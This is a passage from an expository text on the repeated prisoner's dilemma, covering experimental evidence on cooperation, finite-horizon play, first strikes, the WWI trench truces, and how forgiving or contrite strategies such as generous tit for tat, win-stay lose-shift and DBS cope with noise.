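Cooperation is "risk dominant" when the size is at most one half, which here means when δ is at least 0.6. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect then does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; final version 2018) used this measure to compare experiments with different payoffs. The survey pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. About two thirds of the choices came from papers co-written by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

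Cooperation rose with δ, and much more steeply once people had experience. In the survey's estimates for a game like the one here, but with T = 4, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased the predicted share of people who opened with cooperation from 49% to 62% in their first match. By the fifteenth match, the same change increased it from 20% to 81%. Early experiments had found only a weak effect of repetition, probably because each participant played a single match.

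People cooperated little when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. In the seventh match, 14% opened with cooperation in such games, compared with 49% in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. The share varied widely within this second group. At δ = 0.9, it was 30%, 70% or 87%, depending on the payoffs.

The basin of attraction explains more of this variation because it includes S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The equilibrium threshold (T − R)/(T − P) leaves S out, as if players knew that their partner would start by cooperating. In the experiments, cooperation was generally low when the basin was larger than one half, and it increased as the basin shrank below that. Risk dominance did not guarantee that most people would cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating had the higher expected payoff even for a player who thought the other was unlikely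 to cooperate.

Experience also seems to change people's beliefs about strangers. Participants were about 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their partner in the previous match had done so, even though they usually had a new partner. A previous match of 15 rounds instead of five added another 6 points. A few early encounters could therefore lead a group that starts near the edge of the basin to mostly cooperate or mostly defect.

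Most people who didn't attack first were prepared to retaliate. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared the strategies people used in 17 sets of conditions. In 15 of them, most people used always defect, grim trigger or tit for tat. Few people cooperated unconditionally. But not all cooperation is calculated. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study in which people played against robots, found that some players had a persistent bias towards cooperation.

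### When both players know the last round

Backward induction, the argument that a known last round leads both players to defect from the start, can fail if either player doubts even slightly that the other will reason the same way.

Suppose a match lasts exactly 100 rounds and your opponent either plays tit for tat or always defects. You could defect throughout, or you could cooperate until the opponent defects or the last round arrives, and defect from then on. Against tit for tat, the cooperative plan earns 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 points, while constant defection earns 5 + 99 = 104. Against a constant defector, the cooperative plan earns 99 points and constant defection earns 100. The cooperative plan risks 1 point to gain 198, so it has the higher expected score if the chance of meeting tit for tat is above 1/199. For a match of N rounds, the break-even chance is 1/(2N − 1), or one in three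 when there are only two rounds.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, considers an opponent who may be either a tit-for-tat player or fully rational. A rational opponent who defects early reveals that it is not playing tit for tat, and it can then expect defection for the rest of the match. It does better to imitate tit for tat, which gives you more reason to cooperate too, so both players cooperate until close to the end. The number of rounds in which either defects has an upper limit that depends on how likely the opponent is to be a tit-for-tat player, but not on the length of the match.

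A known last round is a reason to attack near the end, but in a long match it may not be a reason to attack at the start. In experiments with a known last round, people cooperate at the start more or less often depending on the payoffs and the length of the match, which backward induction does not predict. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the basin of attraction also explains an important part of this variation.

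The evidence is less clear on how much an uncertain ending helps in itself. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that players in a 2005 experiment cooperated more when the end was uncertain than in matches of the same expected length with a known end. But a later experiment, in which players contributed to a common fund, found no such difference in contributions. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that experienced players behave differently in the two settings, but that researchers still need to establish when and how.

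### Opponents who do not retaliate

Attacking is profitable in every round against a player who always cooperates. Axelrod proved more generally that a nice strategy, meaning one that never attacks first, can withstand every possible challenger only if a single attack at any point in the match has some chance of provoking it. Otherwise, a challenger could gain by attacking at a point where the strategy would not respond.

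You usually don't know in advance whether your partner will retaliate, but you can attack once to find out. Suppose δ = 0.9, and your partner plays either tit for tat or always cooperate. You attack in round 1, then cooperate in round 2 and see whether your partner retaliates. If it does, you cooperate from then on and expect 0.7 points fewer than if you had never attacked. If it doesn't, you attack in every later round and expect 48.2 points instead of 30. The test raises your expected score if the chance that your partner never retaliates is above 1/27, or about 4%.

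If the partners who retaliate play grim trigger instead, a first attack ends cooperation for the rest of the match. Attacking first is then worthwhile only if the chance of meeting an unconditional cooperator is above 4/9 (about 44%). Tit for tat protects itself well enough under the threshold derived above, but it does little to protect unconditional cooperators from players who look for them. Such tests can also go badly when some opponents respond more harshly than tit for tat, as Tester's low finish in Axelrod's second tournament illustrates.

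### First strikes that end the game

In all these examples, the victim can still retaliate after an attack. Axelrod explicitly assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game. If an attack can permanently disable the victim, the threat of retaliation may no longer deter the attacker.

Consider a game with the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, in which an attack on a cooperating player may disable that player. A disabled victim earns nothing from then on, while the attacker earns 5 points in the round of the attack and 2 in each later round, less in total than it would have earned by cooperating. If the victim survives, both players defect for the rest of the match. If both attack in the same round, neither is disabled and both defect from then on, for an expected 10 points each.

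| Chance that an attack disables the victim | You attack, the other cooperates | You cooperate, the other attacks | Attacking pays if the chance that the other attacks is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 9 | 94% |
| One half | 18.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 23 | 0 | 41% |

You expect 30 points if neither player attacks, so in every row you would rather cooperate with a player who is sure to cooperate. But you might still attack out of fear. When a strike is certain to succeed, a 45% chance that the other player is about to attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. You could believe this even about a player that isn't hostile, because you think it is afraid of you.

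In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot for fear that the other might shoot first, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

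Robert Jervis applied similar reasoning to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. The most dangerous case is where attackers have the advantage and the preparations look the same, because a state then cannot protect itself without alarming its neighbours. In the table, if both players become harder to disable, each gains less by striking first and loses less by waiting, so it takes a greater fear of being attacked to make either strike first.

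Players no longer prefer peace when the prize for a successful attack is large enough. If the survivor earned 3 points a round alone, a strike that was certain to succeed would be worth 32 points, and attacking would be the better choice even against a player who was sure to cooperate.

### The trench truces

Axelrod's best-known historical case is the Western Front in the First World War. Between major battles, soldiers on both sides often avoided shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same, disobeying commanders who wanted constant attrition. Axelrod draws on Tony Ashworth's history of trench warfare and, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, treats the opposing units as players in a prisoner's dilemma.

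In Axelrod's view, the truces were possible because the same small units faced each other for long periods. Soldiers who would soon move on would have had less to lose by shooting. He also quotes a British officer who took over part of the line from the French. The French had explained that they never fired first but fired two shots for every one that came over, and that the Germans understood this. The policy was nice, provocable and, because the Germans knew about it, clear.

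The statistician and political scientist Andrew Gelman disputes that there was any dilemma. In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), he argues that the truces have a much simpler explanation: holding fire immediately made the soldiers safer. In a later post on Good Authority, he adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get their men to shoot. He credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with the same point in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book. *When do stories work* (Gelman and Basbøll, 2014) notes that the details Gowa used against Axelrod's reading appear in Axelrod's own account and its sources.

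In the game's terms, Gelman's objection is that T was not greater than R. If a soldier was safer holding his fire even when the enemy would not have shot back, he had no temptation to shoot, and restraint was worthwhile even without a long future or a threat of retaliation.

The French practice of firing two shots for one suggests that the soldiers thought retaliation mattered, but it doesn't settle whether they faced a prisoner's dilemma. A unit might threaten to shoot back because the enemy would otherwise gain by shooting, or because enemy commanders were ordering attacks and reliable retaliation gave enemy soldiers another reason not to carry them out. Supporting Axelrod's reading would require evidence that a unit could have gained by firing first if nobody had fired back. An army trying to wear down its enemy could plausibly gain from this, but it is much less obvious that the men in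 the trench could.

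## How many attacks should be forgiven?

In a game without accidents, a player loses nothing by threatening endless punishment, because a partner who understands the threat never triggers it. Once players make mistakes, retaliation also punishes partners who meant no harm, and the damage it does depends on how long it lasts.

### What slips do to tit for tat

When one of two tit-for-tat players attacks by mistake, they start to take turns attacking, as in the five-round example. If the player whose turn it is to attack then cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate attacks by mistake, both keep attacking every round, because each copies the other, until one of them makes another mistake.

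Suppose every move has the same small chance of flipping to its opposite. A slip by either player turns peace into a feud, and a slip by either turns mutual defection into a feud. Slips also end feuds, half of them in peace and half in mutual defection. These movements balance when the pair spends a quarter of its time at peace, half in feuds and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player then cooperates in 50% of rounds and averages

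¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

This result does not depend on the error rate, because rarer slips make peace, feuds and mutual defection all last longer in the same proportion. This agrees with Molander's (1985) finding, in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, that tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

This is a long-run average, and slips do less damage in short matches. If each move has a 1% chance of a slip, a pair gets through ten rounds without one 82% of the time. The average also assumes that accidental defection and accidental cooperation are equally likely. If accidental defection is three times as likely, a formula in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives an average of only 1.69.

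### How much generosity is safe

Generous tit for tat forgives each defection with probability q. In a feud between two players who use it, one of them has a defection to answer in each round, and the feud ends the first time a player forgives. An accidental defection therefore leads to (1 − q)/q retaliations on average, which is nine if the players forgive 10% of defections and two if they forgive a third.

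Attackers benefit from this generosity too, which limits how large q can be. Consider first a player who attacks once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains T − R = 2 points in the round of the attack. Generous tit for tat retaliates in the next round with chance 1 − q, which costs the attacker R − S = 3 points. If the match is long enough that the next round is almost certain to take place, the attack gains nothing when

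(1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

A constant defector earns T whenever generous tit for tat forgives it and P the rest of the time. It does no better than a cooperator when

qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

Generous tit for tat has to deter both, so the largest safe share is the smaller of the two limits:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 1/3.

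As with ordinary tit for tat, more elaborate patterns of attack do no better. A shorter match lowers the limit on q, because the match is more likely to end before the retaliation comes. At δ = 0.9, attacking occasionally is better than never attacking if q is above 26%. At δ = 2/3, even ordinary tit for tat only just deters an attack, so any generosity would make attacking worthwhile.

The formula comes from Molander, whom Núñez Rodríguez and Neves credit with discovering generous tit for tat. They say that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund rediscovered the strategy in 1992.

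### What generosity buys

Suppose two players each forgive a third of defections, and 1% of moves flip. After the other player cooperates, each cooperates with a probability of 0.99. After the other defects, the probability is ⅓ × 0.99 + ⅔ × 0.01, or 0.337. If u is the share of rounds in which each player cooperates, then

u = 0.99u + 0.337(1 − u), which gives u = 0.337/0.347 = 0.971.

To turn this into a payoff, we also need to know how often the two players' defections coincide. In the formulas of Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the two players' moves in any one round are independent. Both therefore cooperate in 94.3% of rounds (0.971²), exactly one defects in 5.6%, and both defect in 0.1%. Each player averages

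0.943 × 3 + 0.056 × 2.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 2.97.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of q and adds what two kinds of attacker would earn from the generous player in a long match. For simplicity, the attackers' figures leave out slips.

| Share of defections forgiven | Two such players, with 1% slips | A constant defector | A player who attacks every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 2.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
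| 10% | 2.91 | 1.4 | 2.65 |
| One third | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3 |
| One half | 2.98 | 3 | 3.25 |
| All (always cooperate) | 2.99 | 5 | 4 |

Forgiving more defections shortens feuds but lets an exploiter take more. Forgiving 10% of defections recovers most of what tit for tat loses to slips. Raising the share from one third to all of them adds only 0.02 points a round between generous players, but more than doubles a constant defector's score. A player who expects to meet many exploiters therefore has good reason to forgive well under a third of defections, since it gives up little by doing so.

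More frequent mistakes strengthen the case for forgiveness. If 10% of moves are flipped by mistake, two players who forgive 10% of defections average 2.52 points, and two who forgive a third average 2.74. But more frequent mistakes do not raise the limit on how much a player can safely forgive, which depends on what an attacker stands to gain.

### How generosity spreads

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation also ended near one third. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 strategies at random. Each had one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and another after the other player defected. They added a strategy close to tit for tat, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. All 100 strategies started with equal shares of a population, and each share then grew or shrank according to the strategy's payoff against the current mix.

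The strategy closest to always defecting spread first, by exploiting strategies that cooperated too readily. As those strategies died out, its payoff fell to about 1 point a round, and the near-copy of tit for tat began to grow. Much later, a generous strategy replaced all the others. Of the strategies in the sample, it was the closest to cooperating after every cooperation and after a third of defections.

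Generous players would have struggled to displace the defectors alone. A player who forgives a third of defections averages 0.67 points against a constant defector, while defectors earn 1 point from each other. The near-copy of tit for tat averages 0.99 against the same opponent, so it needs far fewer meetings with its own kind to get ahead. Generosity becomes viable only after the near-copy has removed most of the defectors.

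Szabó and Fáth ran a version with 225 evenly spaced strategies, which shows the last stage in more detail. The near-copy of tit for tat was replaced as the most common strategy by one that forgave 8% of defections, then by ones that forgave 15%, 22%, 29% and finally 36%. Of the forgiveness rates in their set, 36% is the closest to one third.

To find out how far such results depend on the particular sample, Núñez Rodríguez and Neves mathematically analysed a population of constant defectors, near-copies of tit for tat and generous players. As long as the generous players do not forgive too much, they take over the whole population from some starting mixtures. With the payoffs used here, if they forgive somewhat more, they and the near-copies of tit for tat can still drive out the defectors, but the two then coexist. The right amount of forgiveness also depends on who meets whom. Szabó and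 Fáth report that in simulations where players meet only their neighbours on a grid, the winning strategy forgave about twice as much as Molander's formula recommends.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

All these strategies respond only to the other player's last move. A player who also considers its own last move can recover from a mistake without forgiving at random. Win-stay, lose-shift does this by changing its move only after earning 1 or 0 points. Nowak and Sigmund call it Pavlov and report its evolutionary success in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993).

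| Round | Two win-stay, lose-shift players | Points | Win-stay, lose-shift v. always defect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 2 | C, D (slip) | 0, 5 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 4 | C, C | 3, 3 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 5 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, D | 0, 5 |

The injured player earned 0 points in round 2, when the slip happened, and so switches to defection in round 3. The player who slipped earned 5 and so defects again. Both then earn 1 point, so both return to cooperation in round 4.

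The pair loses 5 points in the repair, 1 in the round of the slip and 4 in the next. In a tit-for-tat feud they would lose 1 point every round, so win-stay, lose-shift does better if the feud would have lasted more than five rounds. When 1% of moves are slips, two win-stay, lose-shift players average 2.95 points, slightly less than two players who forgive a third of defections.

Against a constant defector, a player following the same rule returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection. The defector therefore exploits that player every second round and averages (T + P)/2 = 3 points per round, the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation.

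Win-stay, lose-shift can hold off such a defector only if 2R > T + P. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides equal 6, so attacking earns more if there is any chance that the match will end. A player who attacks once and then follows win-stay, lose-shift earns 5 points and then 1, instead of 3 and 3 from cooperating. At δ = 0.9, that gives 5.9 points over the two rounds for attacking and 5.7 for cooperating. If R were 3.5 instead of 3, the same attack would earn less than cooperation whenever δ was above 0.6.

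Many studies use a simpler version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. The stability condition then becomes b/c > 2, as in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023). Molander's two limits are equal in this game, and the safe share of attacks to forgive is 1 − c/b. This share rises from one third when b is 1.5 times c to three quarters when b is four times c.

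### Forgiving before or after punishment

Tit for tat forgives without being lenient. A version of grim trigger that waits for three rounds in a row with a defection before defecting forever is lenient but does not forgive. Tit for two tats is both, since it ignores an isolated defection and ends its punishment as soon as the other player cooperates.

Gradual punishes each new defection for longer, answering the other player's first defection with one defection, the second with two, and so on. After each punishment, it offers peace by cooperating for two rounds, whatever the other player does.

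Omega tit for tat plays like tit for tat but counts how long the two players have been taking turns attacking. When the count reaches a threshold, it cooperates twice in a row, which is enough to end a feud with a tit-for-tat player. It also counts erratic behaviour and switches to defection against opponents who seem to play at random.

| Strategy | Further defections after a slip between two copies | Average for a constant defector | Average for attacking every other round |
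|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | One a round, without end | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous tit for tat (one third) | 2 on average | 2.33 | 3 |
| Tit for two tats | None | 1 | 4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Gradual | 2 after the first slip | Falls towards 1 | Falls towards 0.5 |

(The table assumes long matches with no errors apart from the slip in the second column.)

Tit for two tats handles isolated slips best and holds a constant defector to 1 point a round, but players like Tester can exploit it without ever being punished. Generous tit for tat forgives at random, so an attacker cannot know which attacks will go unpunished. A constant defector earns more against generous tit for tat than against tit for two tats, but neither a constant defector nor a player like Tester earns more than 3 points a round against it.

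Gradual looks strongest in the table because it punishes repeated attacks more heavily than isolated ones. In a long match with errors, however, it also counts accidental defections. The tenth defection brings ten rounds of punishment, even if all ten were accidents.

Tournament evidence also favours some generosity under noise. In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament in which noise made it harder for players to monitor each other. Tit for tat did rather poorly, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective. More generosity is not always better, though. In the noisy tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues, the more forgiving strategies tended to rank lower, even though the winners forgave about half the time.

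### People in a noisy game

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people deal with the problem. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard, who played a series of matches with changing partners. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so the expected length of a match was eight rounds. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session.

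In most sessions, the computer changed each move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been changed, but not when their partner's had. Other sessions, all with the largest benefit, used an error rate of 1/16 or no errors.

The table shows behaviour in the last four matches, after participants had time to learn. Leniency is how often players kept cooperating immediately after their partner's first defection. Forgiveness is measured among players who started out cooperating but began defecting after their partner did. It is how often they went back to cooperating in the next round.

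| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(For leniency at the lowest benefit, the paper gives 17% in its text and 29% in a table.)

When the benefit was largest, errors made people more lenient and more forgiving. But both leniency and forgiveness were somewhat higher at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8. This surprised the researchers, although the difference in forgiveness could easily be due to chance.

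The benefit of cooperation also mattered. At the lowest benefit, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and people were much less lenient. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, cooperation could be an equilibrium, and leniency rose to almost two thirds, where it stayed at higher ratios. Forgiveness rose only at the next ratio up. Many people at a ratio of 2 therefore seem to have been lenient without being forgiving. The most common strategy there, with an estimated share of 28%, was the patient version of grim trigger that waits for three bad rounds.

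To estimate such shares, Fudenberg and colleagues compared each participant's choices with 20 candidate strategies. Ordinary tit for tat had a share of only 6% to 9% in the three noisy conditions where cooperation could be an equilibrium. They found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift in any of the conditions with an error rate of 1/8, even at the highest benefit, where it is an equilibrium. That strategy cooperates after mutual defection, which they had expected people to find odd. Most of the leniency seems to have come from people looking back more than one round and waiting for a second or third defection before retaliating, rather than forgiving at random as generous tit for tat does.

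The patience paid off when the benefit was large enough. The researchers simulated what each strategy would earn against the estimated mix of players:

| Benefit ÷ cost | Tit for two tats | Tit for tat | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.02 | 3.73 |
| 2 | 8.69 | 8.71 | 8.40 | 8.53 |
| 2.5 | 14.65 | 14.64 | 12.33 | 11.33 |
| 4 | 29.67 | 29.01 | 23.99 | 21.04 |

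At the lowest benefit, the order reverses and always defect does best. At the highest, tit for two tats earned the most of any strategy that people used, and a player who always defected earned almost a third less than it could have. Yet an estimated 23% of participants defected throughout. Some of them almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that they would have earned more by doing so.

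Lenient players could be exploited, and tit for two tats was not an equilibrium in any condition. At a ratio of 2, a player could have earned about 5% more than the best cooperative strategy by defecting in the first round and then playing the patient version of grim trigger. At a ratio of 4, the best exploitative strategy would have earned only 0.2% more. Hardly anyone used these strategies, and leniency would have been less profitable if many people had.

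Errors can make leniency harder to exploit. Take a version of grim trigger that defects forever only after two consecutive rounds with a defection. An opponent who never makes errors can attack it in the first round and then cooperate, without being punished. When errors are possible, that first attack is risky, because an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, at the highest benefit, this strategy is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%, but not without errors.

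Kindness does not seem to explain much of the patience. After the matches, participants divided money between themselves and a stranger, and those who gave more were not more lenient. Many wrote in a questionnaire that they had kept cooperating after a first defection because they took it for an error. *It's the thought that counts* (2015) reports another experiment, in which participants could see what their partners had intended. Most responded only to intentions and used simpler strategies with shorter memories.

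## How can a player tell an attack from an accident or a deserved reply?

A player can rarely see whether a partner's defection is an attack, a slip, or a punishment for something the player did. The player does best to retaliate against an attack, be patient with a slip, and accept a deserved punishment, but generous tit for tat forgives all three at the same rate.

Treating an accident as an attack can do great harm. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) gives the example of a South Korean airliner that flew over the Soviet Union by mistake in 1983. The Soviets shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard.

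The opposite mistake is to treat attacks as accidents. In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), Axelrod describes a game he staged at a conference in 1988 between an American and a Soviet security expert. Each move had a one-in-six chance of being changed to its opposite. The American defected in six of the nine rounds, five times deliberately, counting on the Soviet player to forgive her. He thought most of these defections were errors, and she outscored him 25 to 15.

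### Keeping track of who is in the wrong

Contrite tit for tat separates attacks from deserved replies by recording each player's standing, which is either good or bad. The economist Robert Sugden proposed the strategy in 1986. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give rules that amount to the following:

1. Both players start in good standing.
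2. In each round, defect if you are in good standing and the other player is in bad standing. Otherwise, cooperate.
3. After each round, update both records. A player who cooperated is now in good standing. A player who defected keeps its good standing only if it had the right to punish, meaning that it was in good standing before the round and the other player was not. Any other defection puts a player in bad standing.

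A player therefore loses its standing by defecting without cause and regains it by cooperating once, even though the other player will probably defect in that round. Here the second player slips in round 2:

| Round | Moves | Points | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | good, good |
| 2 | C, D (slip) | 0, 5 | good, bad |
| 3 | D, C | 5, 0 | good, good |
| 4 | C, C | 3, 3 | good, good |

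Two tit-for-tat players would make the same moves up to round 3, but the second player would then hit back in round 4. A contrite second player doesn't, because the first player had the right to punish it.

The first player doesn't need to know whether the defection in round 2 was deliberate, because someone who attacks on purpose and then cooperates is treated the same as someone who slipped. An attacker loses as many points to the punishment as under tit for tat, so contrite tit for tat deters attacks equally well. Unlike generosity, which restores peace by letting some attacks go unpunished, contrition restores it at the expense of the player at fault. When 1% of moves are slips, two contrite players average about 2.98 points a round, slightly more than two players who forgive a third of defections.

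Both players also have good reason to follow the rules after a slip. At δ = 0.9, the injured player expects 32 points from punishing and 30 from overlooking the defection. The player at fault expects 27 points from accepting the punishment at once and 25.3 from defecting once more before accepting it. As explained earlier, ordinary tit for tat does not give both players this incentive.

According to Boerlijst and colleagues, Sugden showed that contrite tit for tat is evolutionarily stable when mistakes are possible but rare, but Robert Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that always defecting can be stable too. Contrite players can still invade a population of defectors, because they do as well there as tit-for-tat players and need equally few meetings with their own kind.

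Boerlijst and colleagues tested this by simulating populations that began with only constant defectors and occasionally received random new strategies. Contrite tit for tat or close relatives of it prevailed in 79 of 100 populations when T was raised to 5.5, and in 71 when it was lowered to 3.5. The simulations included slips but no misperceptions. They also took the rules of standing as given, so they don't show how players would come to share those rules.

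Remembering the last few rounds can't replace a record of each player's standing. In a long run of alternating defections, only the player who started it is at fault. Once the first defection is further back than a player can remember, the moves they remember are not enough to show who started it.

### When the players' records differ

Contrition works only if both players agree about what happened. Suppose the second player cooperates in round 2, but the first player sees a defection.

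| Round | Actual moves | Standing in the first player's record | Standing in the second player's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C, C (the first player sees C, D) | good, bad | good, good |
| 3 | D, C | good, good | bad, good |
| 4 | C, D | good, bad | good, good |
| 5 | D, C | good, good | bad, good |

The first player punishes the supposed attack in round 3. The second player knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees this punishment as an attack and punishes it in round 4. By then the first player considers the matter settled, so it sees a new attack. By its own record, each player stays in good standing because all its defections were justified. They average 2.5 points a round until another error interrupts the cycle of punishment.

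If a player slips without noticing, the other player's punishment looks like an attack. A contrite player therefore has to know what it actually did, which may differ from what it meant to do.

The next table compares what follows each kind of error when both players use the same strategy. It includes Prudent Pavlov, a variant of win-stay, lose-shift that Boerlijst and colleagues introduced. Prudent Pavlov returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection, instead of one. The sequences begin in round 2, when the error happens. The losses are how far the two players' combined score falls below the 6 points a round they would earn by cooperating.

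| Strategy | After a slip | Points lost | After a misperception | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | CD, DC, CD, DC, ... | 1 a round, without end | CC, DC, CD, DC, ... | 1 a round, without end |
| Generous tit for tat (one third) | As above, until one player forgives | 3 on average | As above, until one player forgives | 2 on average |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CD, DD, CC | 5 | CC, DC, DD, CC | 5 |
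| Contrite tit for tat | CD, DC, CC | 2 | CC, DC, CD, DC, ... | 1 a round, without end |
| Prudent Pavlov | CD, DD, DD, CC | 9 | CC, DC, DD, DD, CC | 9 |

Contrite tit for tat recovers from a slip with a smaller loss of payoff than any other strategy in the table, but it does as badly as ordinary tit for tat after a misperception. Generous tit for tat recovers from both errors because a player using it can end a feud without knowing who started it.

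Win-stay, lose-shift also works without determining who was at fault. After either error, the players reach a round in which both defect, see that they did, and then both cooperate. Prudent Pavlov works the same way, but the players lose more points while recovering from an error, and the longer punishment deters attacks better. Someone who attacks it and then follows the same rule earns 5, 1 and 1 points over three rounds, compared with 9 points from cooperating. This makes attacking unprofitable when δ is above about 0.62, whereas with these payoffs ordinary win-stay, lose-shift never quite deters an attack. Prudent Pavlov's weaknesses are that it exploits unconditional cooperators and lets a constant defector exploit it every third round.

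### Contrition or generosity?

To compare the approaches, Wu and Axelrod added four strategies to the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament: contrite tit for tat, a generous tit for tat that forgave 10% of defections, and win-stay, lose-shift with and without the same amount of generosity. Each move had a 1% chance of flipping to its opposite.

Generous tit for tat scored higher than all 63 original programs, and contrite tit for tat scored higher than all but five. Win-stay, lose-shift scored below 55 of the 63, and its generous version scored below 48. In tests with error rates from 0.1% to 10%, generosity did slightly better than contrition at the lower rates, and contrition did slightly better above 1%.

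Generosity had an advantage because the original programs were not designed to handle errors. A generous player can end a feud no matter whose mistake started it, but a contrite player can end only the feuds it started itself, unless its opponent is also contrite. If a contrite player defects by mistake against tit for tat, it accepts the retaliation, and cooperation resumes. If tit for tat defects by mistake, it treats the contrite player's punishment as a new defection and retaliates, which starts a feud.

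The order changed when Wu and Axelrod put all 67 programs through a simulation like Axelrod's, in which successful programs became more common. Generous tit for tat did well early but then declined. Contrite tit for tat led by generation 1,000 and made up 97% of the population by generation 2,000. By then most of the remaining players could correct their own mistakes, so there was little to gain from forgiving them. Both versions of win-stay, lose-shift fell below one in a million of the population by generation 100, and Wu and Axelrod concluded that the strategy was not robust.

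The 97% supports contrition only where errors are slips, which contrition can repair. The experiment had no other kind of error, so it did not test contrition against misperceptions, which defeat it.

### Learning what the other player usually does

A player can also judge a surprising act by the other player's past behaviour. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, drew inspiration from a British officer's account of the trench truces. A salvo of shells landed while soldiers on both sides were standing in the open. A German soldier climbed up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the British believed him because the apology fitted the German infantry's past behaviour.

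Their program, DBS (short for "derived belief strategy"), applies the same reasoning without needing an apology:

1. Estimate how likely the other player is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, giving more weight to recent rounds. At the start, assume that the other player uses tit for tat.
2. If the other player has responded to an outcome in the same way several times running, treat this response as a firm rule.
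3. If a move breaks a firm rule, assume at first that it was an accident. Keep the rule, but start counting violations. If the other player follows the rule the next time it applies, reset the count to zero.
4. If the count passes a set threshold, conclude that the other player has really changed, and start revising the rules.

In every round, DBS looks ahead and picks the move that should score best against its current model of the opponent. If the opponent normally cooperates after mutual cooperation and punishes defections, a single defection that breaks this pattern does not change the model. DBS then keeps cooperating, but only because cooperation should still score best.

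The threshold has to allow for accidents that happen close together. At an error rate of 10%, a player has an 84% chance of having two accidents in a row at some point in a 200-round match, but only a 1.8% chance of having four in a row. The most successful version of DBS used a threshold of four violations.

Au and Nau entered nine versions in the noisy category of a 2005 competition, which had 165 entries, 200 rounds a match and an error rate of 10%. Seven of the nine finished in the top ten. The best came third with an average of 408 points a match, behind two programs that each received points from 19 helper programs. Tit for two tats came 30th with 388.4 points, and tit for tat came 33rd with 388.2.

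The next table shows how often different outcomes occurred when these programs played the 105 entries that did not belong to such teams.

| Program | Both cooperated | It cooperated, the other defected | It defected, the other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Tit for two tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| Best version of DBS | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% |

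DBS maintained mutual cooperation about as often as tit for two tats but left fewer defections unanswered. It has also done well against later programs, leading the noisy tournaments that Glynatsi and colleagues analysed in 2024.

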